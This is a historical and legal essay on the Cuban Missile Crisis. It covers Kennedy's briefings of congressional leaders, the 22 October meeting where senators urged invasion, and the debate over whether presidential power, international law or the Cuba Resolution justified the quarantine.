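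Carter also briefed two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee individually in October. He saw Leverett Saltonstall, a Massachusetts Republican, on the 12th and John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, on the 15th. The photographic interpreters became almost certain of what they had found at about four o'clock on the afternoon of the 15th, three days after Saltonstall's briefing and hours after Stennis's. The agency evidently worried that the two men would think Carter had misled them. On the 22nd its legislative counsel went to see Stennis, explained the order of events and brought him up to date from a top-secret memorandum, according to the CIA's *Journal Office of Legislative Counsel Monday* (1962). Saltonstall telephoned the next day and said he understood completely.

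McCone apparently gave a third briefing. At the ExComm on 23 October, a speaker who must be McCone described a very long meeting with Clarence Cannon, John Taber, George Mahon and Gerald Ford of the House Appropriations Committee "the day they left". He said that he had predicted missiles in Cuba but told them he had no positive evidence. Zelikow and May date this meeting to mid-September. "The day they left" better fits a date close to the adjournment of 13 October, and McCone was still on his honeymoon in France in early September.

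### Who heard before Congress

Former president Eisenhower learned of the missiles before the congressional leaders did. Kennedy sent McCone to brief him, then spoke to him at 10:40 a.m. on 22 October. The time comes from the contents list of an edition of the tapes in Stoneham Public Library's catalogue, which places the conversation just before a meeting on diplomacy. The Miller Center's *Meeting on Diplomatic Plans for the Crisis* gives the date of that meeting.

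The main allies heard on the same day. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA officer and one of the briefers, described in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972) how the ExComm set the timetable by counting back from the hour of the broadcast. The British would get formal notice about twelve hours ahead, the French and Germans about four hours after the British, and the Canadians after them. Each ambassador or special envoy would hand over a letter from Kennedy and a copy of the speech, and a CIA officer would show the photographs. On Friday the 19th, the Americans had already given a formal briefing to several members of British intelligence who happened to be in Washington that week.

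The British, French and West German leaders were all briefed at least three hours before the American congressional leaders. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, met the American ambassador at about 12:30 p.m. in London, which was 7:30 a.m. in Washington. He looked at the photographs for a few seconds and wondered aloud whether it might have been better to give Khrushchev a private ultimatum. Dean Acheson called on de Gaulle at about noon Washington time. De Gaulle told him that he did not need photographs, since Kennedy would not send someone as eminent as Acheson to misinform him. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was briefed two hours later and promised to be useful.

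Kennedy told the allied governments of his decision only after he had made it. Hugh Gaitskell, the British opposition leader, told the Americans on Tuesday that Prime Minister Macmillan was annoyed at having had so little notice. The CIA officer in London replied that Washington had hoped to deliver the text of the speech twelve hours ahead, but that Kennedy had not settled its wording until late in the day. The allies also had a claim to notice that Congress lacked, because Kennedy expected a Soviet reprisal against Berlin, where Britain and France had troops, and needed their support within hours.

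Some journalists may also have heard before Congress did. On the morning of the 23rd, an ExComm member whom a colleague called George, presumably George Ball, said he had spent about an hour with the columnists Stewart Alsop and James Reston. He had seen them and Al Friendly of the Washington Post the day before. He did not say when that day, so he may have talked to them before, during or after the leaders' meeting. About 125 other reporters attended a background briefing on the evening of the 22nd, after the speech.

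### The recall

Congress was out of session, so Lawrence O'Brien, the president's congressional liaison, had to find its leaders on the Monday itself. Hale Boggs of Louisiana, the House majority whip, was fishing in the Gulf of Mexico on a boat without a radio telephone. According to Roll Call's account of 24 October 1962, reprinted in its *Gone Fishing*, a helicopter landed on an oil rig a quarter of a mile from the boat, and its pilot shouted for Boggs through a megaphone. A second aircraft dropped a corked bottle with a message to telephone O'Brien.

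A hoist lifted Boggs about 150 feet to the top of the rig, and a helicopter flew him to the coast. He changed into a suit, and in New Orleans he had a fifteen-minute lesson that covered how to eject from a two-seat fighter jet. The jet then flew him to Washington, where he reached the White House barely in time for the five o'clock briefing. Boggs (1964), in *Hale Boggs, Oral History Interview*, gave less detail but confirmed the helicopter and the jet.

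Others also came straight from their travels. When the CIA tried to reach Saltonstall that day, it learned that he would go directly to the White House on landing. McCone noted that the whole leadership attended except Senator Carl Hayden of Arizona. The Miller Center's *Meeting with the Congressional Leadership on the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists nine senators and four representatives. More legislators probably attended, since the list seems to include only people whose voices the editors could identify.

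Kennedy brought Rusk, McNamara, McCone, Thompson, Ray Cline of the CIA and Arthur Lundahl, the head of the centre that had interpreted the photographs. History in Pieces adds Vice President Johnson, whom neither McCone nor the Miller Center lists. Johnson was probably there, because at the ExComm the next morning a speaker who was evidently Johnson proposed that McCone see Russell and Fulbright, and compared the leaders' mood after the speech with their mood "here".

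McCone and Roll Call put the start of the meeting at 5:00, while History in Pieces puts it at 5:30, ninety minutes before the speech. Both could be right if the White House summoned the leaders for 5:00 and Kennedy started late. McCone recorded that the meeting ended at 6:35, so it lasted between 65 and 95 minutes.

### The meeting of 22 October

McCone opened with a summary of the intelligence. He had cleared the text with the president, Robert Kennedy and Bundy, and had changed it to suit them. His memorandum of the meeting, which the State Department later published, gives the order of the discussion. He drafted it two days after the meeting and mostly paraphrased, so the tape is a better source for what people said. History News Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis, October 22* quotes the tape at length.

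Hickenlooper asked when the missiles would be ready to fire, and McCone gave the figures from that morning's intelligence report. Hickenlooper then asked whether Cuba had anything to do with the fighting between China and India. McCone had no information either way, and Thompson thought it more likely that Cuba would lead to a showdown over Berlin. Rusk said that hard-liners seemed to be gaining the upper hand in Moscow. Russell asked Rusk whether there would ever be a better time to act. Rusk saw no prospect of one, and Russell, who had not yet heard the president's plan, evidently took this as a reason not to wait.

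Kennedy then went through the week, starting with the first photographs. If the United States attacked, he said, the crews in Cuba might fire missiles at American cities. He repeated the warning about Berlin that he had given the Joint Chiefs, and said that an air strike would miss some of the missiles. He would start with a limited naval blockade of Cuba, to avoid giving Khrushchev an excuse for a complete blockade of Berlin. It would stop only offensive weapons and let petroleum through for the time being. Preparations for an air strike or an invasion would continue. He admitted that he did not know how the Soviets would respond, and he invited strong disagreement with "what at least we've set out to do".

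#### Russell

Russell disagreed at once. He told the president that he could not "stay silent under these circumstances" and live with himself. Kennedy had repeatedly warned the Soviets not to create an offensive capability in Cuba, and they had done it anyway, so Russell thought no further warning was necessary. He wanted an invasion as soon as the army could assemble the troops. He argued that delay would give Soviet fighters in Cuba more time to attack shipping or bomb Miami, and that an invasion would then cost more men. A blockade, he thought, would alert the enemy and spread American forces around the world.

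He acknowledged that his course was risky, but said that the country would have to risk nuclear war some day and that he doubted Khrushchev would start one over Cuba. He argued that further delay would persuade the Soviets that the Americans were afraid to fight. He also gave a legal ground, pointing out that Kennedy himself had relied on the right of self-defence.

Kennedy first answered that an invasion needed more than 90,000 men in the landings, and that the armed forces would take several days to assemble them. Russell said that they could be assembled, and Kennedy replied that he was already assembling them. He then told the whole room that anyone who wanted to invade Cuba had to accept that the Soviets might fire missiles that were ready, which he called "one hell of a gamble". "We've got to take a chance somewhere, sometime," Russell answered, if the country wanted to remain a great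 power. He apologised for his persistence and reminded the president that Kennedy had asked for opinions.

Russell and Kennedy agreed on more than their tone suggested. Russell accepted that the troops were not ready, and Kennedy accepted that he might have to use them. They differed over what to do in the meantime. Kennedy wanted to use those days to find out whether pressure would work, while Russell thought any advance announcement would cost American lives. McCone noticed that Russell never explicitly asked for a surprise attack but did not recommend a warning either.

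Deseret News' *Lawmakers pushed JFK to take military action against Cuba* (1994), a report on the release of the tapes, quotes Russell as telling Kennedy that Khrushchev "has once again rattled his missiles and we must react". The reporter probably took this wording from McCone's memorandum, since it nearly matches McCone's paraphrase and does not appear among the remarks that History News Network quotes from the tape.

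#### Questions about the invasion

Other leaders questioned the military plans. Halleck recalled McNamara telling them recently that an invasion of Cuba would take three months to prepare. McNamara now said he could be ready in seven days. Russell also objected that keeping nuclear bombers in the air as a precaution would wear out the ageing B-47s. McNamara replied that the air force had the spare parts in position and could continue the flights indefinitely.

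Carl Vinson of Georgia, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, asked whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved the invasion plans. McNamara said that they had, and that they had worked on the plans for ten months and submitted them to the president several times. McCone added a note that Vinson had not asked whether the Chiefs approved of the blockade. McCone knew from the meeting of 20 October that they did not. McNamara's answer was accurate, but nobody in the room corrected any impression Vinson may have had that the Chiefs supported the president's choice.

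Halleck asked whether the government was absolutely sure that the weapons were offensive, and Kennedy said that it was. McNamara then said that one might question whether the missiles were offensive, but not the IL-28s, the Soviet light bombers in Cuba. McCone called this "a most unusual statement" and wrote that nobody had raised such a doubt before. McNamara's remark must have puzzled the leaders, who had just heard the president justify a blockade on the grounds that the missiles were offensive.

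#### Saltonstall and the law

When the leaders asked about the allies, Kennedy read them a message from Macmillan, who promised support at the United Nations and warned of danger to Berlin, Turkey, Pakistan and Iran. Many of the senators distrusted the plan to go through the OAS because they expected it to cause delay. Saltonstall asked whether a blockade would be legal without OAS support. Kennedy said it probably would not be, but that he would go ahead anyway.

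The answer was frank, but Saltonstall had asked only about international approval. Neither McCone nor History News Network reports that any leader said the president needed congressional consent or asked him to recall Congress for a vote. The leaders who objected most strongly wanted him to decide on his own to use more force.

#### Fulbright

Fulbright, unlike Russell, thought the blockade was more dangerous than an invasion as well as weaker. He argued that if the navy damaged or sank a Soviet ship that refused to stop, the United States would have started a war with the Soviet Union. An invasion, in his view, would be a matter between the United States and Cuba. Cuba did not belong to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, and had no mutual defence treaty with Moscow. He reasoned that the sites were Cuban even if Russians were working there, so the Soviets would have no right to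 treat an attack on them as an attack on the Soviet Union.

When Kennedy asked Fulbright what he favoured, Fulbright called for "an invasion, and an all-out one, and as quickly as possible". According to History News Network, he had also said that trying for a solution at the United Nations would be better than a blockade, a suggestion that McCone left out of his memorandum. Fulbright was the only critic known to have suggested diplomacy, though he dropped the idea when Kennedy pressed him.

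McNamara reminded him that some 8,000 Soviet personnel manned the bases and that an invasion would begin with air strikes on them. Kennedy said it would be foolish to expect the Russians not to see this as "a far more direct thrust" than stopping their ships, and that they would take Berlin at once. If the crisis was heading towards nuclear war, he wanted to escalate with some degree of control.

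Kennedy's argument was stronger, because he was predicting what the Soviets would do after Americans had killed thousands of their soldiers, while Fulbright was describing what they were legally entitled to resent. McCone records Fulbright saying that the Russians placed little value on human life, but that was a poor reason to expect them to ignore the deaths. Fulbright was right, though, that a blockade was dangerous. On 4 September, with Fulbright in the room, Kennedy himself had called a blockade of Cuba an act of war. On the morning after the leaders' meeting, the ExComm discussed how to make sure that the first ship it stopped was carrying weapons, because disabling one that had none would be a poor way to start.

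Fulbright later gave a milder account of the meeting. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Fulbright, 1986*, he recalled that two alternatives were under discussion, an air strike, possibly with a landing, and an embargo on further shipments. He also recalled a belief that none of the missiles was operational yet. But on the tape Kennedy speaks of missiles "which are ready to fire", and he had chosen between the two alternatives before the leaders arrived.

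#### Vinson, Hickenlooper and the end of the meeting

Vinson urged that any American strike use maximum force and finish quickly, though he did not insist on an immediate attack. He reasoned that a quick, forceful strike would keep American losses low and that the Cuban people would soon go over to the winning side.

Hickenlooper also favoured direct military action. He argued that turning back Soviet ships on the high seas would humiliate Moscow more than losing 5,000 soldiers it had secretly stationed in Cuba. The date of this statement is uncertain. McCone recorded it in the last paragraph of his memorandum, directly after mentioning a further meeting planned for 24 October, so "this meeting" could mean that one or the leadership meeting on the 22nd. The 22nd is more likely, because McCone found Hickenlooper much more satisfied on the 23rd than he had been at the leadership meeting, which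 implies that he had already complained.

Kennedy told the leaders that an air strike might end with the destruction of fifteen American cities. Every course was full of hazards, he said, so the people best off were those "whose advice is not taken". He agreed with Russell that Khrushchev would threaten war whatever the Americans did. "We start here, then we see where we go," he said, and left to make his speech.

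The leaders did not vote, and Kennedy did not change the plan. Boggs remembered Kennedy as completely calm, with no sign of strain. His account, given less than six months after Kennedy's assassination, omits the leaders' objections. History News Network describes Kennedy on the tape as impatient and struggling to control his exasperation.

### The next two days

Several leaders viewed the plan more favorably after hearing it on television. At the ExComm on the morning of the 23rd, a speaker, possibly Johnson, said he had watched the broadcast with Russell and Fulbright and found their attitude much improved. The leaders had met privately with Kennedy for more than an hour, but the speaker thought they had learned things from the speech that nobody had quite said at the meeting, in particular the reassuring point that the president would prevent the use of the missiles against the United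 States.

The ExComm then discussed how many more members of Congress to brief. One speaker wanted to include more than had come the night before and suggested sending officials to see some of them, Gerald Ford in particular. Another, apparently the president, told McCone to see the people Johnson had proposed and any others he thought useful, but not too many. "They just feed on each other," he said. He was also worried about the question of why the government had not found the missiles sooner. Robert Kennedy had asked it for the record, and Zelikow and May suspect that the brothers had planned this to hear how McCone would answer. McCone was a Republican who had warned of Soviet missiles since August, so the president's critics would take his answer seriously, and it could also do damage.

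McCone proposed to telephone Eisenhower for permission to quote his opinion, as a soldier, to members of Congress. He had wanted to quote it at the leaders' meeting but feared breaking a confidence. This suggests that Eisenhower's view would have helped the president's case with the leaders demanding an invasion.

That day McCone talked to Russell, Hickenlooper and Vinson, and described the conversations in the State Department's *Memorandum for the file, October 23*. He summed up Russell's attitude as "reserved approval". Russell still preferred an air strike and an invasion. He doubted the blockade would work and worried about a confrontation with Soviet ships. He accepted the blockade only because it would lead to the next phase, in which the United States would remove the missiles at a time and by means of its own choosing. At first he thought the speech had not established a clear right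 to take military action, but McCone went through the text with him until he agreed that it allowed the president to act without further notice.

Hickenlooper approved of everything, including the further action he expected. He trusted the president but feared that some of his advisers would push him into compromise. Vinson also liked the speech but had concluded that military action would be necessary. He thought the planned 250,000 men too few and wanted 500,000 to land at ten or more places at once. He and Russell pressed McCone for the Joint Chiefs' position, which they had not heard the night before. McCone told them that the Chiefs had favoured a surprise strike. He called their position reasonable given their responsibilities but said he opposed it. None of the three legislators thought the United States should have attacked by surprise, though Russell would have preferred a warning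 followed by a military operation.

McCone's report is good evidence that the three men had become less hostile, but the way he won them over complicates that evidence. He told Russell and Vinson that he thought the United States must aim to remove Castro as well as the missiles, a goal Kennedy had not announced. He also presented the blockade as the warning that made later action possible. Russell approved of a policy that he expected to end in an invasion. McCone, who shared much of that expectation, was the only person to record the conversations. His memorandum does not mention Fulbright, the other senator whom Johnson had wanted him to see.

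Kennedy met the leaders again on 24 October, the day the quarantine took effect. The Miller Center's *Meetings with Staff and Congressional Leadership on the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists nine legislators: Dirksen, Fulbright, Hickenlooper, Hubert Humphrey, Thomas Kuchel, Mansfield, Russell, George Smathers and Vinson. All nine had been at the first meeting. McCone, McNamara and Rusk came again, and Bundy, Nitze and Robert Lovett were also there for at least part of the meeting. According to Zelikow and May, McCone told the leaders that Russian pilots were flying about half of the MiG fighters in Cuba. That detail might have been useful to them on 22 October, when Fulbright argued that an attack on Cuba would not be an attack on the Soviet Union.

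Boggs recalled three or four such meetings that week, though he may have been counting other visits to the White House. After one, he told reporters the United States was prepared to get the missiles out by whatever means necessary. He believed he was the only leader to say so publicly, and that the press had carried the remark all over the world.

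## The case that the president's own power was enough

The simplest defence of the ExComm is that it needed no authority. An adviser gives no orders, so he needs only the president's invitation. Kennedy could have consulted thirteen officials, or three, or his brother alone, without affecting whether his order was lawful. The Constitution says little about advisers. Article II lets the president require written opinions from the heads of the executive departments, but it does not require him to ask for them, and it does not stop him from asking anyone else.

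Rusk described the group's role similarly. Towards one o'clock on 19 October, according to Teaching American History, he told the others that the decision was not theirs but the president's, to be made "in consultation with his constitutional advisers", and that their task was to give him fully prepared alternatives. He then divided them into two teams, one to work out the blockade and the other the air strike. He did not say who the constitutional advisers were, though the phrase suggests that some of the eighteen people on the list did not qualify. Harold Macmillan made a similar point in his introduction to *Thirteen Days*, where he praised Kennedy for refusing to spread the final responsibility over his colleagues.

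This argument meets most legal objections to the ExComm's membership. Kennedy broke no rule by leaving McDermott out or by listening to Acheson, because neither man's opinion bound him. But the argument depends entirely on the president's own power. If he needed the consent of Congress to blockade Cuba, the ExComm could not have given it to him, whoever its members were.

### The opinions of 19 October

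Before the advisers debated the military options that morning, Rusk asked for an account of the law. He turned to Leonard Meeker, the deputy legal adviser at the State Department, who was keeping the record. But Robert Kennedy said "Mr. Katzenbach", and Rusk called first on Katzenbach, who was Kennedy's deputy. Katzenbach said that the president had ample constitutional and statutory authority to take any military measures he needed. Meeker's analysis was similar, and he added that a declaration of war would make the American position worse.

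Other advisers saw some use in a declaration of war. Colman (2019), in *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’*, reports that Thompson thought the Soviets would be more likely to respect a blockade with a formal legal basis. Ball thought a declaration would show the allies where they stood, and Rusk valued the rights that international law gives to a country at war. The president opposed one because he expected it to increase the pressure on him to attack the missile sites. These arguments all concerned a declaration's practical effects rather than whether Congress had a right to a say.

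The fullest written version of the president's case is an unsigned memorandum of the same date from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962) concluded that the president, as commander in chief, could order a blockade without a declaration of war or the prior consent of Congress, "with or without" the Cuba Resolution he had signed on 3 October. It also expressed doubt that Congress could limit this right.

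The author called the old doctrine that a blockade requires a state of war "utterly tautological", because lawyers had defined blockade as a right that existed only in wartime and so inferred a war whenever they saw one. The author argued that the United States could claim all the rights of a blockading power and leave others to decide what to call the situation. Some governments would call it a declaration of war against Cuba, but the author thought that unavoidable. No foreign state could argue that a war did or did not exist by pointing to whether Americans had followed their own constitutional procedures.

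It is uncertain who wrote this memorandum. The Justice Department's editors suggest Meeker, perhaps with Katzenbach's help, partly because the author cites neither of two earlier Justice Department opinions on Cuba. Hulme (2023), in *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis*, treats Meeker as the author without qualification. But in the Library of Congress' *Interview with Leonard Meeker*, Meeker said that Rusk gave him little more than four and a half hours to write a memorandum, alone and in secret, and that he based it on the Rio Treaty, the 1947 defence pact of the American states. The published memorandum does not mention that treaty. The Ocracoke Observer's *Ambassador Leonard Meeker on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014) also gives his memorandum a different title, and Colman cites one from Meeker to Rusk dated 18 October. The memorandum Meeker recalled may well be a separate document.

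The authorship matters because the Justice Department was still citing the memorandum in 2001, in an opinion on the president's power to fight terrorists and the countries that support them. Meeker and Katzenbach agreed with its main conclusion about presidential power, whether or not either of them wrote it.

### The precedents

The argument relies on three earlier blockades. Lincoln blockaded the southern ports in 1861, and the Supreme Court upheld the blockade in the *Prize Cases*. The Court found that a state of war existed in fact and did not suggest that Lincoln should have sought a declaration from Congress. But Lincoln was responding to a rebellion that had already captured a federal fort. The framers expected a president to act alone in such a case, and they gave Congress the power to "declare" war instead of to "make" it partly so that he could repel attacks. Cuba had not attacked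 the United States. Lincoln also summoned Congress, which met that July and approved what he had done.

In the second case, President William McKinley blockaded Spanish-held Cuba on 22 April 1898, three days before Congress declared war. The author correctly took this as proof that McKinley had not depended on a declaration. But two days before the blockade, Congress had passed a joint resolution directing him to use the armed forces to make Spain give up the island. The case therefore shows that a president can act without a formal declaration of war, but not that he can act without Congress.

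Truman's blockade of Korea in 1950 is the strongest of the three precedents, since he ordered it without asking Congress. But North Korea had invaded the South, and the United Nations Security Council had asked its members to help. The author evidently saw this difference, and wrote that the Cuba Resolution served a purpose like that of the 1898 resolution and the Security Council's action. A president who blockaded a country that had attacked nobody, without any vote supporting him, would have gone further than Lincoln, McKinley or Truman.

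Presidential practice short of war is stronger evidence. The United States had bombarded and occupied the Mexican port of Vera Cruz without a declaration, and the author noted many similar cases. Hulme, who argues that Congress authorised the quarantine, still doubts that many people would seriously dispute Kennedy's power to order it under Article II alone. Fisher, in *Scholarly Support for Presidential Wars*, trusts scholarly opinion much less. He argues that for half a century political scientists and historians credited presidents with "magical qualities of expertise and good intentions" and neglected the legal limits on them. If he is right, wide agreement about Article II partly reflects scholars' admiration for presidents such as Kennedy.

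### The United Nations Charter and the Rio Treaty

A blockade also stops other countries' ships, so the president's power under American law did not settle whether it was legal under international law. The most difficult legal problem, according to the unsigned memorandum, was the United Nations Charter. Article 2 forbids the threat or use of force against other states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and Article 42 gives the power to impose blockades to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

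American officials began looking for a way around this difficulty before anyone had photographed a missile. Rostow (1962), in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, told Bundy on 31 August that it might be crucial to establish a clear legal basis for any move against Cuba, because without one their own inhibitions would hold them back. He advised against relying on "the raw Monroe Doctrine", the 1823 warning to European powers to keep out of the Americas, and pointed to the Rio Treaty instead. On 30 August, Norbert Schlei of the Justice Department had told Robert Kennedy that international law would permit even relatively extreme measures to remove a Soviet missile base.

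Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, was more doubtful in September. In his analysis, which Colman found in the department's files, a wartime blockade was hard to justify because the United States was not at war with Cuba. A "pacific" blockade, the milder kind that nineteenth-century powers had used to collect debts, had to be a proportionate response to a specific wrong and normally affected only the blockaded country's own ships. The Organization of American States could support a blockade by a two-thirds vote, but that might count as "enforcement action". Article 53 of the UN Charter allows regional bodies to take such action only with the Security Council's authority, which the Soviet veto made impossible to get.

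On 19 October the lawyers disagreed about the legal basis for action. Katzenbach thought self-defence was enough, and Acheson called it "an entirely sufficient justification". Meeker pointed out that putting missiles in Cuba was not an armed attack. He proposed using the Rio Treaty, whose sixth article covers dangers to the Americas that fall short of armed attack. Under it, the members could meet as an "Organ of Consultation" and recommend measures including armed force. Meeker thought the United States had a reasonably good argument that this was not enforcement action, and could in any case keep the Security Council from voting against it.

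The unsigned memorandum took a third position, that the United States could act first on behalf of the regional organisation and promptly ask for its approval afterwards. The author thought this would be hard to defend for an assault on Cuba, but that a blockade was different because the president could lift it if the vote went against him. This position is much narrower than Katzenbach's statement that the president could take "any needed military measures", which on its face included an invasion.

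Robert Kennedy said that the president would be in an impossible position if he went to the OAS and lost the vote, or if it delayed. Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary for Latin America, expected fourteen votes at once and perhaps as many as nineteen within a day, but would not guarantee them. As the meeting broke up, Robert Kennedy said that there was ample legal basis for a blockade. Meeker agreed, provided that the American states passed a suitable resolution. "That's all political; it's not legal," Kennedy answered. On his way out he told Katzenbach, half humorously, to remember whom he was working for. Katzenbach had given his legal opinion on the president's power in front of the president's brother, who was also his own superior.

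### The vote and the proclamation

President Kennedy accepted Meeker's view of international law but did not let it limit him. He had told Saltonstall that he would go ahead even without the OAS. Colman quotes the tape, on which the president used the word "illegal", and adds that Kennedy suggested he might consider a declaration of war if the OAS refused. Kennedy evidently believed that American law already gave him the power to act. In his answer, he brought in Congress only as a possible way to fix a defect in international law.

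He did not have to test this, because Rusk won the OAS vote on 23 October. The vote was less independent than its unanimity suggests. The organisation had expelled Castro's government in January, and the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Colman cites, attributes the result partly to "deft coercion" through American economic aid. Kennedy had also announced the policy the evening before the members voted on it.

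Kennedy signed the quarantine proclamation the same day, after the vote. He based it on the Constitution, statutes, and the resolutions of the American states and Congress. It covered surface-to-surface missiles, bombers, bombs, air-to-surface rockets, warheads and the equipment to operate them, and it let the secretary of defense add to the list. In *Memorandum from Katzenbach to Attorney General Kennedy, October 23*, Katzenbach explained how the draft would work. The navy could stop and search any ship bound for Cuba, send it to another port if it carried prohibited weapons, and seize it if it refused to go. A ship that turned away from Cuba would be free from search. Robert Kennedy had asked whether the navy could also search Soviet ships not bound for Cuba, and Katzenbach thought it could, for example by searching every vessel within a defined area.

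The State Department argued that the quarantine was milder than a blockade because it kept out only certain weapons, whereas a blockade tried to force a country to submit by crushing its economy. The government left self-defence out of its legal case because, Chayes later explained, relying on it would have implied that each nation could decide such matters for itself. Kennedy's speech still emphasised the danger to American cities, so the public heard an argument that his lawyers had chosen not to use.

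### Wright's criticism and Chayes's reply

Quincy Wright, an American international lawyer, rejected this reasoning in 1963. He argued that the United States had failed in three duties: to respect the freedom of the seas, to take threats to the peace to the United Nations before acting alone, and to refrain from force except against an armed attack or with United Nations authority. He also argued that Cuba had the right to accept the missiles, since a sovereign state may take any measures on its own territory that it thinks necessary for its defence, unless a treaty forbids them.

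Several officials agreed with parts of this in private. Richard Gardner of the American mission to the United Nations wrote during the crisis that "a blockade cannot be justified by its selectivity or by using some other name". His colleague Richard Pedersen admitted in December that the missiles in Cuba and those in Turkey were equally legal. The British government's lawyers agreed that the quarantine was not a pacific blockade, because it applied to third countries' ships. They also doubted the self-defence argument, since the American action seemed designed to stop a threat from becoming imminent.

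Chayes replied in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1963 that using a regional organisation had not weakened the United Nations as the "paramount organization". The Security Council had discussed the crisis, and the secretary-general had taken an active part in settling it. Harlan Cleveland, who headed the State Department office for international organisations, had tried to stop the article. He feared the Soviet Union could use the same doctrine to send the Warsaw Pact against an east European country trying to free itself.

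Most American lawyers who published an opinion took the government's side. Edward Re, for instance, defended the quarantine in *The Quarantine of Cuba in International Law*, which a member of Congress had printed in the Congressional Record. But Wright had the stronger argument on the text of the Charter. Chayes himself had thought in September that Article 53 and the Soviet veto ruled out regional action. The missiles made the danger to the Americas much easier to prove, but the Soviet Union still had its veto.

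Even if Wright's criticisms were correct, they would not show that Kennedy exceeded his powers under American law, because they would have applied equally to a quarantine that Congress had voted for. The unsigned memorandum went further and treated international rules as irrelevant to the president's constitutional authority. This oversimplifies, because Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, and the Senate had consented to both the Charter and the Rio Treaty.

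### Acheson on survival and Neustadt on technology

Acheson thought the lawyers on both sides had misunderstood the problem. Speaking after Wright and Chayes at the American Society of International Law's panel on the quarantine on 25 April 1963, he said the survival of states is not a matter of law. In his view, the Soviet Union had challenged the power and prestige of the United States, and law did not deal with such questions.

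Rusk (1976), in *Reflections on War and Peace, Collective Security*, found some truth in the remark and suggested adding another: "In a nuclear world, the survival of nations may depend upon law." The lawyer Brunson MacChesney (1963) had answered earlier, in an editorial printed with *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*. He wrote that if lawyers defined self-defence so narrowly that a threatened state could not lawfully respond, the state would respond anyway, outside the law or above it. He preferred a wider definition that could still hold governments to moderate measures.

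Acheson's argument has two further weaknesses as a defence of what Kennedy did. First, it assumes that the country's survival was at stake before Kennedy acted. According to an American estimate of 27 October, the missiles in Cuba would add more than 40 percent to the first salvo the Soviet Union could fire at the continental United States. That was a serious change, but the Soviets would still have been behind, and McNamara had called the problem "primarily a domestic political" one. On 19 October Acheson had said that the missiles were "in the hands of a madman", meaning Castro, but Soviet crews manned them. Second, even if survival overrides the law, the argument doesn't explain why the president rather than Congress should decide how to survive.

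Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised Kennedy, told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that "when it comes to action risking war, technology has modified the Constitution". He reasoned that secrecy, complexity and lack of time left the president as the only person in the system able to exercise the necessary judgement. Katzenbach claimed that the Constitution had always given presidents this power, whereas Neustadt thought nuclear weapons had forced the change. His argument therefore depends on whether he was right about what those weapons required.

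### Six days

Neustadt was clearly right about an attack already under way. If the Soviets had launched a missile from Cuba, the president would have had minutes to respond, too little time for Congress to do anything useful. An encounter between an American destroyer and a Soviet ship would have given him little more time. Kennedy needed the authority to respond before either event happened.

The tightest deadline in the record of 19 October was for an air strike. Taylor said that a strike needed 48 hours' notice and would be possible for only a few more days, until the missiles became operational. An attack on Sunday morning required a decision at once, and one on Monday required a decision by Saturday. That would have been a strong reason not to recall Congress if Kennedy had chosen the strike, but he chose a blockade, which was much slower. Thompson insisted on 24 hours between announcing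 the blockade and enforcing it, so that Moscow could send instructions to its captains. Rusk wanted a pause in which both sides could step back.

The complexity of the decision was a reason to include experts, but that did not require excluding legislators. Kennedy's advisers had a better practical argument for secrecy. Robert Kennedy maintained in his memoir that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would have chosen a different and far more dangerous course. Sorensen also credited secrecy with giving the president time to think. The record of 19 October supports them. That morning Bundy announced that he had changed his mind during a sleepless night and now wanted an air strike, as did Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor. Taylor said that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike. By late afternoon, after a few more hours of private argument, McNamara and the military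 representatives had come to think that a strike could follow a failed blockade. Robert Kennedy seized on this and said that the decision now seemed fairly clear.

Secrecy protected the deliberations from the Soviets and the press. Telling a few senators may or may not have put that secrecy at risk, but a good reason for secrecy does not create a legal power. The need for secrecy also ended with Kennedy's broadcast. The government then obtained the consent of Latin American states before it stopped a ship, and it kept up the quarantine for nearly four weeks. Kennedy could have recalled Congress for a vote in the days after the broadcast, as Lincoln had done in 1861, although members would have had to interrupt their election campaigns.

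Defenders of Kennedy's decision rely on one of two different claims. If Article II lets a president order a blockade on his own authority, as Katzenbach believed and the memorandum argued, then he needs no emergency and could plan one for six months without having to consult Congress first. If the power comes from the speed and secrecy of nuclear crises, as Neustadt argued, then it shrinks when there is time, and Kennedy had six days before he announced the blockade and nearly two more before he enforced it. The first claim covers everything he did, but its best precedents all involved an earlier attack or an earlier vote. The second is easier to accept but covers much less of what happened that week.

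## The case that Congress had already authorised the action

On 3 October 1962, nineteen days before he announced the quarantine, Kennedy signed the Cuba Resolution, a law about Soviet arms in Cuba that Congress had passed almost unanimously. According to the Justice Department's memorandum of 19 October, the president could order a blockade with or without the resolution. Hulme gives it much more weight, arguing that Congress formally authorised the use of force before the missiles were discovered, and that people who cite the crisis as the model of a president acting alone have misunderstood it. If he is right, Kennedy's position was much like that of McKinley, who already had a vote of Congress behind him when he blockaded Cuba in 1898.

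### From the September warnings to the vote

Some of the resolution's wording goes back to the afternoon of 4 September, when Kennedy and his advisers were drafting his first public warning. On the tape that Naftali and Zelikow published, Rusk reads out a sentence promising that the United States would restrict Cuba's armed strength "by whatever means". Kennedy replied that the statement needed something more at the end, or people would call for a blockade right away. The drafters dropped the sentence. In the final version Kennedy promised to prevent the Castro regime "by whatever means may be necessary" from acting against any part of the hemisphere. Bundy had brought in that phrase from another draft. About missiles that could hit targets on the ground, Kennedy said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if they appeared in Cuba, which left him free to decide how to respond.

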